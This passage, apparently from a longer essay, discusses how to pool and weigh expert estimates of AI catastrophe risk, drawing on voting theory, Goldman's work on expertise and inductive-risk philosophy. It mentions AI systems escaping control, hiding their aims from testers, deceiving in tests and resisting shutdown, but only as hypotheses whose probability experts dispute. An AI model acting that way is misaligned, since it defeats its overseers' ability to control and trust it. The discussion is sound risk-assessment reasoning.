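The effect of a larger panel is fairly easy to work out in log-odds. Suppose each expert's estimate equals the true log-odds plus a shared bias *B* and a personal error. The personal errors have mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Any two of them have correlation *r*, because the experts read the same papers and talk to one another.

When an analyst averages *n* estimates, *B* comes through unchanged. The personal errors partly cancel. Their sum has *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n*−1) covariances of *rs*², so the variance of their average is

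(1/*n*²) × [*ns*² + *n*(*n*−1)*rs*²] = *s*²(*r* + (1−*r*)/*n*).

Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the pooled estimate:

*B*² + *s*²(*r* + (1−*r*)/*n*).

If *B* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and *r* = 0.3, one expert has an expected squared error of 1 + 2.25 = 3.25. A bias of 1 in log-odds would turn a true probability of 5% into about 12.5%. Using ten experts reduces the expected squared error to about 1.83, but adding ninety more only reduces it to 1.69, and no number of experts can reduce it below 1.675. This means the odds from one expert are typically wrong by a factor of about six, and the odds from an unlimited panel by a factor of about 3.6.

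*Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) gives the same result as (*a*−*c*)/*N* + *c*, where *N* is the number of experts, *a* is the squared error of one expert and *c* is the part of that error that any two experts share. In the example, *a* is 3.25 and *c* is 1.675, so adding experts reduces only the contribution of the remaining 1.575.

That difference, *s*²(1−*r*), is also the expected variance among the experts' answers. So the observed disagreement on a panel measures the error that averaging can remove, and it contains no information about *B*. If all the experts owned shares in the same company and leaned the same way, they might agree closely and look very reliable.

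Taking the median doesn't solve this problem. Dietrich and List prove that the median becomes more and more accurate as the panel grows if the experts' errors are independent and each expert has less than a 50% chance of overestimating and less than a 50% chance of underestimating. But if bias raises each expert's chance of erring in one direction above 50%, adding independent experts makes the median more likely to err in that direction. If each of eleven independent experts has a 70% chance of overestimating the risk, their median has a 92% chance of being too high. With 101 such experts, it is almost certain to be too high. Dietrich and List also find that shared influences, such as evidence that misleads everyone, normally limit how reliable the median can become, however many experts join.

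### When opposite biases cancel

Experts on AI don't all lean the same way, so a company researcher who errs low may offset a safety researcher who errs high. In the formula, *B* then stands for the average bias of the whole panel, which is zero only if the low errors and the high errors add up to the same amount. If company researchers err by −1 in log-odds and safety researchers by +2, the biases cancel when there are two company researchers for every safety researcher. A panel with equal numbers of each, which most people would call balanced, has an average bias of +0.5.

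To choose the right proportions, an organiser would need to know the size of each bias, which requires knowing the true probability. An experiment like Spamann's could show that the two sides' estimates differ by 3, but not whether the biases are −1 and +2, −3 and 0, or 0 and +3. If the panel had equal numbers from each side, the net bias would be +0.5, −1.5 or +1.5 respectively.

Experts with opposing biases can still be useful to a critical listener. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) describes a model by Krishna and Morgan in which two experts who know the truth speak in turn. If their biases point in opposite directions, the decision-maker always benefits from hearing both, although the experts never reveal everything they know. This benefit depends on the decision-maker considering why each expert gave that answer, which a pooling formula doesn't do.

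An analyst who knows the bias can easily correct it. If a panel tends to estimate too high, the analyst can take a figure below the median, such as the estimate a third of the way up from the lowest. *Crowd control* (2020) reports experiments in which a similar correction worked. People tend to underestimate large quantities, so the researchers shifted the median of a group's estimates upwards and used the result to choose which estimates to show participants. These participants improved more than those who saw estimates close to the unshifted median. But the researchers had learned how far to shift from earlier tasks of the same kind with known answers, and analysts of AI risk have no set of past AI catastrophes to learn from.

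### Exaggeration and the median

So far the experts have reported what they believe, but an expert who knows the formula may be able to shift the result by reporting something else. Averages make this easy. In the panel of five, the expert who believes the risk is 20% will think the arithmetic mean of 23% is too high, and she can bring it down to exactly 20% by reporting 3.9%. With the mean of log-odds, the expert who believes 1% can bring the combined estimate to 1% by reporting about one in a million. An expert who reports exactly zero makes that estimate zero, unless another expert reports 100%, in which case the formula gives no answer.

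If the others expect this, they have a reason to exaggerate in response, and the estimates may then reflect the experts' tactics more than the risk.

Experts can't pull the median toward the result they want by exaggerating. The expert who estimates 1% thinks the panel's median of 5% is too high, but she is already below it, so lowering her estimate to 0.001% would change nothing. She could move the median only by giving an estimate above it, which would make the result worse for her. If she said 30%, the median would rise to 20%. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Black with first showing in 1948 that the median is *strategy-proof*, meaning that nobody can do better by misreporting.

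The result requires each expert to have *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that the expert likes one outcome best and never becomes happier as the panel's figure moves further from it in either direction. This seems reasonable for many experts, but a company employee with financial reasons to welcome both a very low estimate and a very high one might dislike anything in between, and the guarantee wouldn't cover that employee.

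Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which other rules give no one a reason to misreport, treat everyone equally, and never pass over an outcome that would suit somebody better and nobody worse. All of them take the median of the real ballots and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than voters.

With five experts, an organiser can add up to four fixed ballots before taking the median. Four ballots at 0% make the panel's answer the lowest real estimate, 0.1%. Four at 100% make it the highest, 90%, and ballots at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% make it 20%. No expert could gain by lying under any of these rules, but whoever chose the fixed ballots would largely determine the answer.

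Experts often have several probabilities to report, such as the chance that an accident would kill at most a thousand people, at most a million, and so on. *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) extends Moulin's result to estimates of this kind. In the simplest version, the analyst takes the median of the experts' probabilities at each threshold. No expert can then bring the panel's probability at any threshold closer to the one they want by misreporting, even if nobody knows in advance which threshold will matter to the regulator. A weighted average of the experts' probabilities doesn't have this property unless one expert has all the weight.

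Laraki and Varloot also describe a version that preserves more of a disagreement. Suppose two of five experts are certain that an accident would stay below some threshold, and the other three are certain that it wouldn't. The median gives a probability of zero that it stays below. With evenly spaced fixed ballots, the probability is 40%, which matches the two experts' share of the panel. Laraki and Varloot had in mind events such as eruptions and irreversible warming, where a regulator can't simply pay experts by results.

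Strategy-proof rules give experts no incentive to misreport the result they want the panel to announce, but that result may differ from what they believe. In Moulin's theorem, each person reports the outcome they like best, and Laraki and Varloot likewise define honesty as reporting one's "preferred output". Suppose an expert believes the risk is 5% but owns shares and would most like the panel to announce 0.1%. The median gives her no reason to report anything other than 0.1%. Experts' reports match their beliefs only if they want the panel to agree with what they privately think, and a stake can make them want a different result. Strategy-proof rules also cannot help when motivated reasoning has already changed the belief.

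Even experts who want the panel to share their beliefs may have a reason to lie when the questions are linked. Suppose three of them estimate the probability that somebody builds a dangerous system and the probability that it escapes control once built. The probability of an escape is the product of the two.

| | Somebody builds it | It escapes if built | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
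| Expert 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Expert 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The medians of the parts multiply to 0.25, but the median of the final answers is 0.10, so the panel contradicts itself. Dietrich and List suggest that a panel could agree on the parts first and calculate the rest from them. The panel would then announce 0.25, which is higher than the first expert wants. If he says 0.2 instead of 0.5 for the first question, the median for that question falls to 0.2 and the product falls to the 0.10 he wanted. Fault trees like the one Baum and colleagues used have the same structure but more parts, so an expert has more estimates he could change in this way.

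Dietrich and List (2023) prove in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* that, apart from trivial cases, any rule for pooling probabilities over a set of propositions that respects unanimous agreement either makes one person a dictator or can reward a misreport. Laraki and Varloot avoid this result by guarding only against manipulation of the probabilities of staying below each threshold on a single scale. Experts may not exploit a manipulable rule, since they would need a good idea of what the others would say, and some may care about telling the truth.

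### Weights learned from results

Equal weights are a poor choice if some experts are far more biased than others, and computer scientists have studied how to learn better ones. Abels and colleagues propose a method in which experts rate several options, and an algorithm chooses one, observes how well it turned out, and adjusts each expert's weight before the next decision. The weights can be negative, so an expert who is reliably wrong is almost as useful as one who is reliably right, and only experts whose advice is unrelated to the results are useless.

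They also simulated polarised panels, in which experts belonged to one of two camps and often repeated their camp's shared opinion. The more often they did so, the worse the learned weights performed, because the panel was getting closer to having only two independent opinions.

Their mathematics suggests that, if the two camps' errors are independent, the analyst should average the estimates within each camp and then weight each average by its accuracy. Suppose one camp has ten members, the other has forty, and the members of both have the error figures from the earlier example. The larger camp should get about 52% of the weight, whereas a simple average of all fifty people would give it 80%. This would largely remove the advantage of packing a panel with allies. But the analyst needs to know each camp's error, including the part its members share, and can measure that only by comparing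 estimates with outcomes.

On average, the algorithm needed feedback on about 100 decisions to overtake the best single expert, although its strongest version was ahead of the rival methods after ten. On real people's answers to tasks such as telling genuine smiles from fake ones, it usually beat a plain average, but the average did better in one data set where the experts were similar and fairly good. Analysts have no such series of outcomes for AI catastrophe, and a first catastrophe could well leave nobody to learn from it. An analyst could instead set the weights from test questions, but would have to assume that an expert's bias on those carries over to questions about extinction.

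Without a record of outcomes, even estimates from honest and unbiased experts are hard to combine. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) gives an example equivalent to two coin tosses. An event happens if the coins land differently, and each expert sees only one coin, so both estimate 50%. Together they have enough information to know the answer, but no formula can recover it from two estimates of 50%.

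Experts' estimates can also be too cautious when each expert has only part of the evidence. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from zero to one. Two experts see one toss each, both heads, and both estimate a two-thirds chance of heads on the next toss. Someone who had seen both tosses would say three-quarters, so the analyst should move the average further from the starting point of one-half. This adjustment depends on the experts having seen different tosses, because if they had both seen the same one, two-thirds would be right.

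A cautious analyst might instead move the experts' average toward one-half. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (2026) identifies the rule with the smallest worst-case error when each expert reports a median for an unknown quantity between 0 and 1, under certain assumptions about how their information overlaps. With *n* experts, the rule keeps only 1/*n* of the distance between their average and one-half. If ten experts' reports average 0.10, it gives 0.46.

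Arieli and colleagues reach a similarly bleak result for probabilities. They consider many honest experts with independent evidence, and an analyst who doesn't know what probability the experts started from. As the panel grows, no formula is guaranteed to do appreciably better than ignoring everyone and saying 50%. That is the worst case, and simple averages may do much better in ordinary ones. An analyst who knew the starting probability could combine the forecasts properly, but for AI catastrophe, that probability is one of the main things the experts disagree about.

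## What would make an expert both unbiased and informed?

Pooling can't remove a bias that nobody knows how to measure, so a decision-maker might look for a neutral expert to weigh the estimates instead of using a formula. But nobody can directly observe whether a person is unbiased or well informed. Whoever appoints the expert has to rely on indirect signs, and different signs favor different candidates.

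### Three tests of bias

A stake is the easiest thing to check for, because shares, salaries and grants leave records that an official can ask to see. But someone with no stake can still be biased. A retired physicist who owns no AI shares may have believed for fifty years that machines can't think, and he may dismiss evidence that an engineer with shares would take seriously. Spamann's law students became biased without any money at stake. Excluding everyone with a stake would also rule out people who would have done the job well. Some of the forensic experts Murrie studied showed no bias, although they thought one side had hired them.

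If reputations and moral causes count as stakes, almost nobody who knows the subject is unbiased. Officials mostly count money, because they can document it, and this favours safety advocates. Excluding shareholders would disqualify many company researchers but few advocates, while excluding campaigners would probably have the opposite effect.

Some appointers prefer people who have never taken a public position and so have none to defend. This test admits people with strong private convictions, including employees whose company discourages them from speaking. Ambitious people will also keep quiet once they learn that silence is a qualification. The test excludes most of those who have studied the question, because researchers normally publish their conclusions. Someone who published an estimate of 5% and later raised it to 15%, with reasons, would fail, even though her record is good evidence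 that she changes her mind.

The remaining option is to watch how candidates behave, as seismic-hazard studies do when they ask experts to evaluate everyone's models instead of defending their own. Impartial people change their minds in response to evidence, can state the other side's case in a way that side accepts, and apply the same standard to both sides. Whoever appoints the experts can test for each of these, though none of the tests is fully reliable.

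An expert's changes of mind can help show whether she is biased. An honest estimate already includes whatever she expects to learn, so a researcher who says 10% today but expects to say 15% next year should say 15% now. Over a long run, her upward and downward revisions should therefore roughly cancel in total size, and nobody should be able to predict them from her employer's interests. But a record of revisions is easy to misread. Suppose she gives catastrophe a 1% chance in each of the next ten years, for a total of 9.6%. If five years pass without one, the chance for the rest of the decade is 4.9%. Her estimate fell every year, as her employer would wish, but only because fewer years remained. Similarly, an expert who seems stubborn may have seen no evidence that should change her estimate.

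To test whether candidates can state the other side's case, an appointer could have each of them write two pages for it, mix these with pages by real members of that side, and ask other members to pick out the candidates' pages. Hiding the names makes it harder for that side to fail candidates it dislikes. A good trial lawyer would pass easily and still argue for the client, while an impartial candidate who writes badly might fail. Babcock and colleagues found that listing the weaknesses in one's own case reduced bias. Because they assigned the exercise at random, their result supports making experts do it, but it is little evidence of whether people who are good at it were less biased to begin with.

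To test whether a candidate holds all evidence to the same standard, the appointer could give them two papers with similar methods, one finding that an AI system resisted being shut down and the other finding that it didn't, and ask them to list the flaws in each. A candidate who finds eight flaws in one and two in the other looks biased, unless the first paper really is worse. Showing different people the same paper with its result reversed would avoid that problem. But like Spamann's method, it detects bias in a group, and the appointer wants to know about one person.

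### Producing an estimate and judging one

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. The primary questions of a field are the ones its researchers want to answer, such as whether an AI system could hide its aims from the people testing it. The secondary questions are about the state of the debate: what evidence exists, what arguments people have drawn from it, and what prominent researchers make of them. An expert in the full sense knows a great deal about both and has largely true beliefs. Goldman concedes that someone who thoroughly knows only the secondary questions might count as an expert in a weaker sense.

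An expert who produces an estimate needs primary knowledge. To put a probability on a treacherous turn, she has to know how people train AI systems and what their tests tend to miss. Someone who only judges other people's estimates could perhaps manage with less, as a referee can find a hole in a proof she could never have written. Goldman lists what a novice usually lacks: knowledge of the expert's premises, the ability to tell how well they support the conclusion, and knowledge of the objections and replies. A competent judge needs all three, but doesn't need to be able to invent the argument.

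Judging an argument takes less experience than making it, but how much less depends on the argument. A careful outsider can catch the error if a paper multiplies six probabilities as though they were independent when two of them are connected. But when an argument depends on whether a result from small models will hold in much larger ones, judging it may require nearly as much experience as making it.

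Primary knowledge also creates a difficulty unrelated to stakes. Goldman, borrowing a term from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, calls it "direct calibration" when scientists use their own opinions on a subject to decide how far to trust a colleague. A researcher who thinks the risk is 1% will tend to think less of the judgement of someone who says 20%, even when she is acting in good faith. An informed integrator therefore tends to give more weight to people who agree with her. Novices have no such opinions, or don't trust the ones they have, so they need other evidence.

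### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Suppose a senator who knows nothing about machine learning hears a company researcher put the risk at 1% and a safety researcher put it at 20%. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that she can try to assess either the issue or the two people, and that assessing the issue herself is extremely unpromising because she lacks the experts' training. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence she could use to assess the people.

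She can begin with the arguments. Much of what the experts say will be *esoteric*, meaning that she can't tell whether it is true, but she can still notice if one of them answers every point while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks she may reasonably take the fuller answers as a sign of greater expertise. He is warier of speed and polish, because coaching can produce them. In the AI dispute, both sides have had years to prepare replies, so counting unanswered points may produce a tie or favour whoever speaks last. A company researcher might also leave a good point unanswered because the reply would reveal something about an unreleased product.

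The senator could count heads instead. Goldman shows when this is a mistake by comparing how likely experts are to say something if it is true and if it is false. Say that one expert, X, would call AI dangerous with probability 0.6 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't. Hearing X say so should double the senator's odds. When a second expert, Y, agrees, she should multiply the odds again by

P(Y agrees | X said it, and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X said it, and it is false).

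If Y is just as reliable and formed his opinion independently, his agreement adds another factor of two. If Y simply repeats X, both probabilities are 1 and his agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if he follows X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. A senator who started at 10% should move to 18% after hearing X and to 31% after hearing an independent Y, but she should stay at 18% no matter how many of X's followers agree with him.

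Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came through one fellowship, and colleagues at one company are likely to have seen the same internal results, so neither group offers many independent opinions. Goldman still thinks the number of experts who agree can matter. Scientists often criticise one another, so near-unanimity among them could be strong evidence. But when experts are divided, a smaller group may deserve more weight because its members are more reliable or more independent, and a novice will seldom know whether they are. The senator would also have to decide who counts as an expert on AI catastrophe, which is part of the dispute.

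Credentials, and ratings by other experts, are Goldman's third source. A doctorate shows that established researchers were satisfied with someone's methods and grasp of basic facts, so it is another form of agreement and shares its weaknesses. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that a person can train and test models, but no examining board has ever been in a position to certify that someone can estimate the chance of human extinction, which is the skill that matters in this dispute. If the senator asks a famous professor to rate the two witnesses, the professor will probably use direct calibration.

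### Evidence of interests

Knowing the experts' interests is more practical, because a novice can often discover them. Goldman argues that if a novice has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, no evidence of bias in the rival, and nothing else to go on, the novice should trust the rival more. He cites Friedberg and colleagues' study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

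The rule doesn't help when both experts have interests, as Goldman admits often happens. The senator might still learn something by considering what each expert would be expected to say. In an invented example, 30% of company researchers would call the risk serious if it were, and 2% would if it weren't. For safety advocates, the figures are 98% and 70%. The senator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is serious.

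| What she hears | Chance of hearing it if the risk is serious | Chance if it isn't | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company researcher warns | 30% | 2% | 94% |
| Company researcher reassures | 70% | 98% | 42% |
| Safety advocate warns | 98% | 70% | 58% |
| Safety advocate reassures | 2% | 30% | 6% |

An expert's statement is strong evidence when it goes against their interest, but adds little when their interest makes it predictable. The decision-maker is most likely to hear the predictable kind. If the company researcher reassures her and the advocate warns her, and they formed their views independently, the two effects cancel exactly and her estimate returns to 50%.

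She would also struggle to say which statements about AI go against the speaker's interest. AI companies can also profit from alarm, so a warning from their staff may deserve much less than 94%. Nobody has measured the percentages in the table. The cancer-drug study could compare two sets of sponsors, but AI has no group of experts without interests to serve as a baseline.

Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole field, because it is hard for outsiders to see. Researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate how strongly their evidence supports their findings, and a field may overlook evidence because people with certain viewpoints never entered it. Either problem could exist in AI safety or the wider AI industry, and a senator would not find it by checking every witness's finances.

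### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check some answers they couldn't have worked out themselves, because a statement that only experts can judge at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, a driver who can't diagnose an engine can tell whether it runs after the repair. If an expert keeps getting such questions right, she must know something that other people don't.

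An expert's good track record can also be evidence about people who have no record of their own. The expert's students have probably learned some of the same methods, and the expert can vouch for other people. A few verified records could therefore support trust in a large profession.

The method works badly for AI catastrophe, mainly because the outcome is known too late to use. If a catastrophe happens, the evidence favors the expert who said 20%, but the policy has already failed. If the period passes without one, the expert who said 1% had given that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the expert who said 20% had given it 0.80, so the evidence favors the first by a factor of only about 1.24 (0.99/0.80). A senator who thought the two equally credible at the start should end up with 55% confidence in the 1% expert and 45% in the other. If the estimates cover thirty years, she would have to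 wait that long for this small shift.

Goldman's favourite examples also have many possible answers. A doctor who chooses the right drug from thousands was probably not guessing. Whether a catastrophe happens is a yes-or-no question, which is much easier to guess correctly. If 1,000 pundits answer ten such questions by tossing coins, about one will get them all right, and that record is likely to get the person invited to testify. A record is evidence of skill only if it includes every forecast the person made.

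The senator could look at related questions that resolve sooner, such as how well AI systems will do on some test next year. Some experts have surely forecast these better than others, which shows that they understand progress in AI. But the estimate also depends on whether people can control these systems, and a person could be right about how fast they improve and wrong about control, or the reverse. No one has a proven record on AI catastrophe itself, so the senator also can't rely on the students or recommendations of someone who does.

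### Experts outside their own field

A brilliant record in another subject is even weaker evidence of expertise. The title of Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) refers to experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne holds that an expert in a field must have enough of its evidence and enough skill to interpret it.

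Many questions need evidence or skills from several fields. Ballantyne calls them "hybridized", and one of his examples is what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which draws on geology, climatology and other fields. The risk of AI catastrophe is also a hybridized question, because it depends on how AI systems work, computer security, the behaviour of competing companies and governments, and perhaps biology. Hardly anyone is an expert in all of these, so nearly everyone who gives a single overall probability, including people whom newspapers call AI experts, is trespassing outside their expertise.

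Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer, including the following two. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to add, as when an engineer dismisses the whole safety literature as science fiction or a safety theorist says the details of today's systems don't matter. That may be true, but it is hard to know without learning the field. The second is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the question. A trespasser who claims this needs to explain why well-informed people still disagree.

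Experts who judge questions outside their field can argue that their skill carries over, and experiments Ballantyne cites suggest that it does so a short way, though many researchers doubt that it carries far. In one, boys shot BB guns at an underwater target, and those who had heard an explanation of how water bends light adjusted faster when the depth changed. In another, historians and high-school students tried to explain the Battle of Lexington from conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places and periods still did better than the students. People also apply skills where they don't fit. When experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters answered with a number. A statistician who treats AI catastrophe like the failure rate of a lightbulb would be making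 a similar mistake. Ballantyne adds that people who lack knowledge in a field often don't know enough to notice what they're missing.

Ballantyne's advice is to gain the missing expertise, or to hold confident opinions only on narrower questions. A security specialist might estimate the chance that a system with given abilities would escape from a given network, and leave others to judge whether anyone will build such a system. That is sensible, but it leaves nobody responsible for the whole estimate. He also recommends working with colleagues from the other fields, who can check an outsider's conclusions. He acknowledges that the outsider then has to choose colleagues whose views fairly represent their field, which is Goldman's problem again.

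Other writers think this is too strict. Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, argues that crossing boundaries is justified more often than Ballantyne allows. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, agree that trespassers often have relevant skills and evidence, but add that they must also know how and to whom to defer. That is a useful requirement for an integrator, especially one appointed from an adjacent field. A Noahpinion blog post, *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, raises the question of who gets to assign intellectual territory. In AI, most sceptics are trespassers if risk is a question for safety researchers, but many of the best-known worriers are trespassers if it is a question for people who build AI systems.

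### The objection that nobody is free of values

Some philosophers would say that the search for a neutral expert rests on a mistake about science. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, points out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Before the first atomic test, the Manhattan Project's scientists accepted the hypothesis that it wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner wondered how high a probability they had required, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

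A little algebra shows how this would affect an expert who has to call an AI system safe or unsafe. Let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous, *C* the cost of releasing a dangerous system and *D* the cost of delaying a safe one. Release has an expected cost of *pC* and delay an expected cost of (1−*p*)*D*, so release is better when

*p* < *D*/(*C* + *D*).

The threshold is about 9% if *C* is ten times *D*, and about 0.1% if *C* is a thousand times *D*. Two unbiased experts who both believe that the chance of danger is 1% could therefore disagree about whether to call the system safe.

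The natural reply is that experts should report the 1% and let someone else set the threshold. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argues that the scientist's proper job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept them. He points out that a scientist who says a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus can't know how much harm an error would do, because somebody may use the batch on children or only on monkeys. If the scientist reports a probability instead, each user can weigh it against the harm an error would do in their own case.

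Rudner had anticipated this, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, so reporting it still involves a value judgement. Taken literally, this isn't very convincing, since people can be 1% confident of something without first accepting a theory about their confidence. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed and tries to repair it, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. The repair is somewhat persuasive for AI. A researcher may not choose what she privately believes, but she does choose whether to tell a government "1%", "between 0.1% and 10%" or "too uncertain to say", and she can foresee their different effects.

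*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) gives a stronger answer, because its examples concern choices that scientists make before they have any probability to report. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined slides of the female rats' livers for tumours. Another pathologist re-examined the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three readings gave different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists also disagreed among themselves and settled cases by majority vote.

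A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and the government may then regulate dioxin too loosely. One who calls them all cancers will produce the opposite error. Hiding the doses from the pathologists couldn't fully solve this, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver in other ways. The regulator sees only the final count and can't undo the choices behind it. People who test AI systems must face similar choices, for example when a system gives a false answer that could be a deception or a mistake.

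Douglas found that interpreting results raises the same difficulty. With 50 rats at each dose, the study couldn't detect one extra cancer per hundred rats, so finding no effect at the lowest dose didn't show that the dose was safe. Similarly, an AI system that does something dangerous in 1% of tests has about a 61% chance of getting through 50 independent tests without doing it. Whether to call that result reassuring depends partly on whether one worries more about missing a real danger or raising a false alarm.

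Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, maintains that Douglas and others have failed to refute Jeffrey, or the philosopher Isaac Levi, who separated decisions about what to believe from decisions about how to act. But an appointer doesn't have to wait for philosophers to settle the dispute. Douglas distinguishes weighing the consequences of error from seeing something because one wants to see it, and rejects the second, so experts can have values and still be unbiased.

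Experts have to be careful about borderline cases. An expert who counts every doubtful case as dangerous, out of caution, will push the estimate up just as surely as one whose employer is paying for alarm. Unlike the paid expert, though, the cautious one can say what she did. If she reports that 12 tests out of 1,000 showed deception and another 30 were unclear, a decision-maker can use 1.2% or, counting the unclear tests, 4.2%. Rudner made a similar point when he wrote that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about their value judgements.

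### Criteria an appointer could check

An appointer could combine several criteria to identify a neutral expert, since no single one is enough. The first four criteria below concern bias, the next four concern knowledge, and the last concerns values.

| Criterion | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses stakes | A signed list of shares, pay, grants, causes and public positions | Reveals a motive without showing whether it causes error |
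| Changes estimates on evidence | Dated estimates with reasons, including changes against the candidate's interest | Short records prove little, and small changes are easy to stage |
| States each side's case | Members of each side try to pick out the candidate's unsigned statement | A skilled advocate can pass |
| Applies one standard | Lists flaws in papers with similar methods and opposite results | Someone has to judge that the papers are equally good |
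| Knows the debate | An exam on arguments and objections, with half the questions from each side | Rewards vocabulary as well as understanding |
| Judges technical arguments | Looks for errors that examiners have planted in papers | Arguments about catastrophe have no answer key |
| Has an accurate record | A score for every forecast on a list fixed in advance | Skill on short-term questions may not carry over |
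| Knows when to defer | Names the questions outside her competence, and whom she would ask | A biased choice of advisers biases the result |
| Declares value choices | Records borderline decisions and recalculates the estimate the other way | Covers only the choices she notices |

The first of three invented candidates is a company researcher who has tested AI systems for six years and owns $3 million in shares. She discloses the shares, and her dated notes show one change against her apparent interest, though only one, when she raised her risk estimate from 1% to 2% after a worrying test. She finds nine of the ten errors planted in technical papers. But when she writes the case for serious risk, safety researchers can tell at once that she isn't one of them, because she has the AI turning evil and they think an indifferent AI could do serious harm. She also sees no need to ask anyone how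 governments would behave. She is well informed about one part of the question but seems not to have understood the people she would be judging.

The safety advocate runs a grant-funded charity and has told a parliamentary committee that the risk is 20%. A test based on stakes or public positions would reject him. Yet he gets the best mark in the exam, and company engineers can't tell his statement of their case from their own. He once lowered his estimate from 30% and published his reasons. But when he reads the matched papers, he lists seven flaws in the reassuring one and two in the alarming one. If the examiners matched the papers well, he judges the two sides by different standards even though he knows both sides' arguments.

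The statistician has spent 25 years on drug trials. She has no AI shares, no public position and no friends in the field, and she finds the same statistical faults in both papers. She scores well on old forecasts about drug approvals, but that may be weak evidence of how well she would judge AI. She fails half the exam and misses that one of the papers tested a system whose developers had removed its safety training, so the result is weak evidence about the version on sale. When the appointer asks where she would defer to others, she names almost every technical question.

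She could spend six months learning the subject, but somebody would have to teach her. At the company, most of her teachers would think the risk is small, and at the charity, most would think it is large. Splitting the time equally would give her both sets of arguments, provided that each side chose good teachers. By then she would also have opinions of her own, and she would use them to decide which teachers to trust.

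## Is a knowledgeable expert with a stake better than a neutral outsider?

Choosing between the company researcher and the statistician means weighing a probable bias against a lack of knowledge. Both lead to errors, and simple arithmetic in log-odds shows how those errors compare. All figures in this example are invented.

Suppose the researcher's log-odds estimates are too low by 1 on average, which divides the odds by about 2.7, and her random errors have a variance of 1. Her expected squared error is 1² + 1 = 2. The statistician has no bias, but she knows so little about AI that her random errors have a variance of 4, which is also her expected squared error. A decision-maker who can listen to only one of them should choose the biased researcher.

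Listening to both is better still. Say the researcher has a bias of *b* and gets a weight of *w*, and the statistician gets the rest of the weight. If their errors are independent, the expected squared error of the weighted average is

*w*²(*b*² + 1) + 4(1−*w*)².

The error is smallest when *w* = 4/(*b*² + 5). With a bias of 1, the researcher should get two-thirds of the weight and the statistician one-third, which reduces the error to about 1.33.

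| Researcher's bias | Error, researcher alone | Error, statistician alone | Best weight on researcher | Error with best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 80% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 67% | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 44% | 2.22 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 29% | 2.86 | 3.50 |

The statistician becomes the better single source once the researcher's bias exceeds √3, or about 1.73, which shifts the odds by a factor of 5.6. The researcher still deserves some weight after that, because she knows things the statistician doesn't. Even with a bias of 3, which shifts the odds by a factor of 20, she gets 29% of the weight.

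The decision-maker needs to know the size of the bias to find the best weight. The gap between the two estimates is a poor guide to it, because random error alone gives the gap a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2, more than twice the size of a bias of 1. Averaging the gap over 20 independent pairs of researchers and statisticians would reduce the standard deviation to 0.5, but the average gap would measure the researchers' bias only if the statisticians had none.

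Equal weights are a reasonable fallback in this example. They give a more accurate estimate than the statistician alone when the bias is below about 3.3, and than the researcher alone when it is above about 0.6. But those limits depend on the variances, which are also hard to measure, and on the errors being independent. The errors might not be independent if the statistician learned the subject from the company's engineers.

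Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found the same trade-off among reviewers who judge medical research proposals at the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefits of their expertise were at least as large as the harm from their bias, so Li warns that looking for impartial reviewers could lead to worse decisions. The reviewers' biases came from personal preferences about research, so they resemble an academic's stake in AI more than a shareholder's.

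### Conflicts and expertise on drug committees

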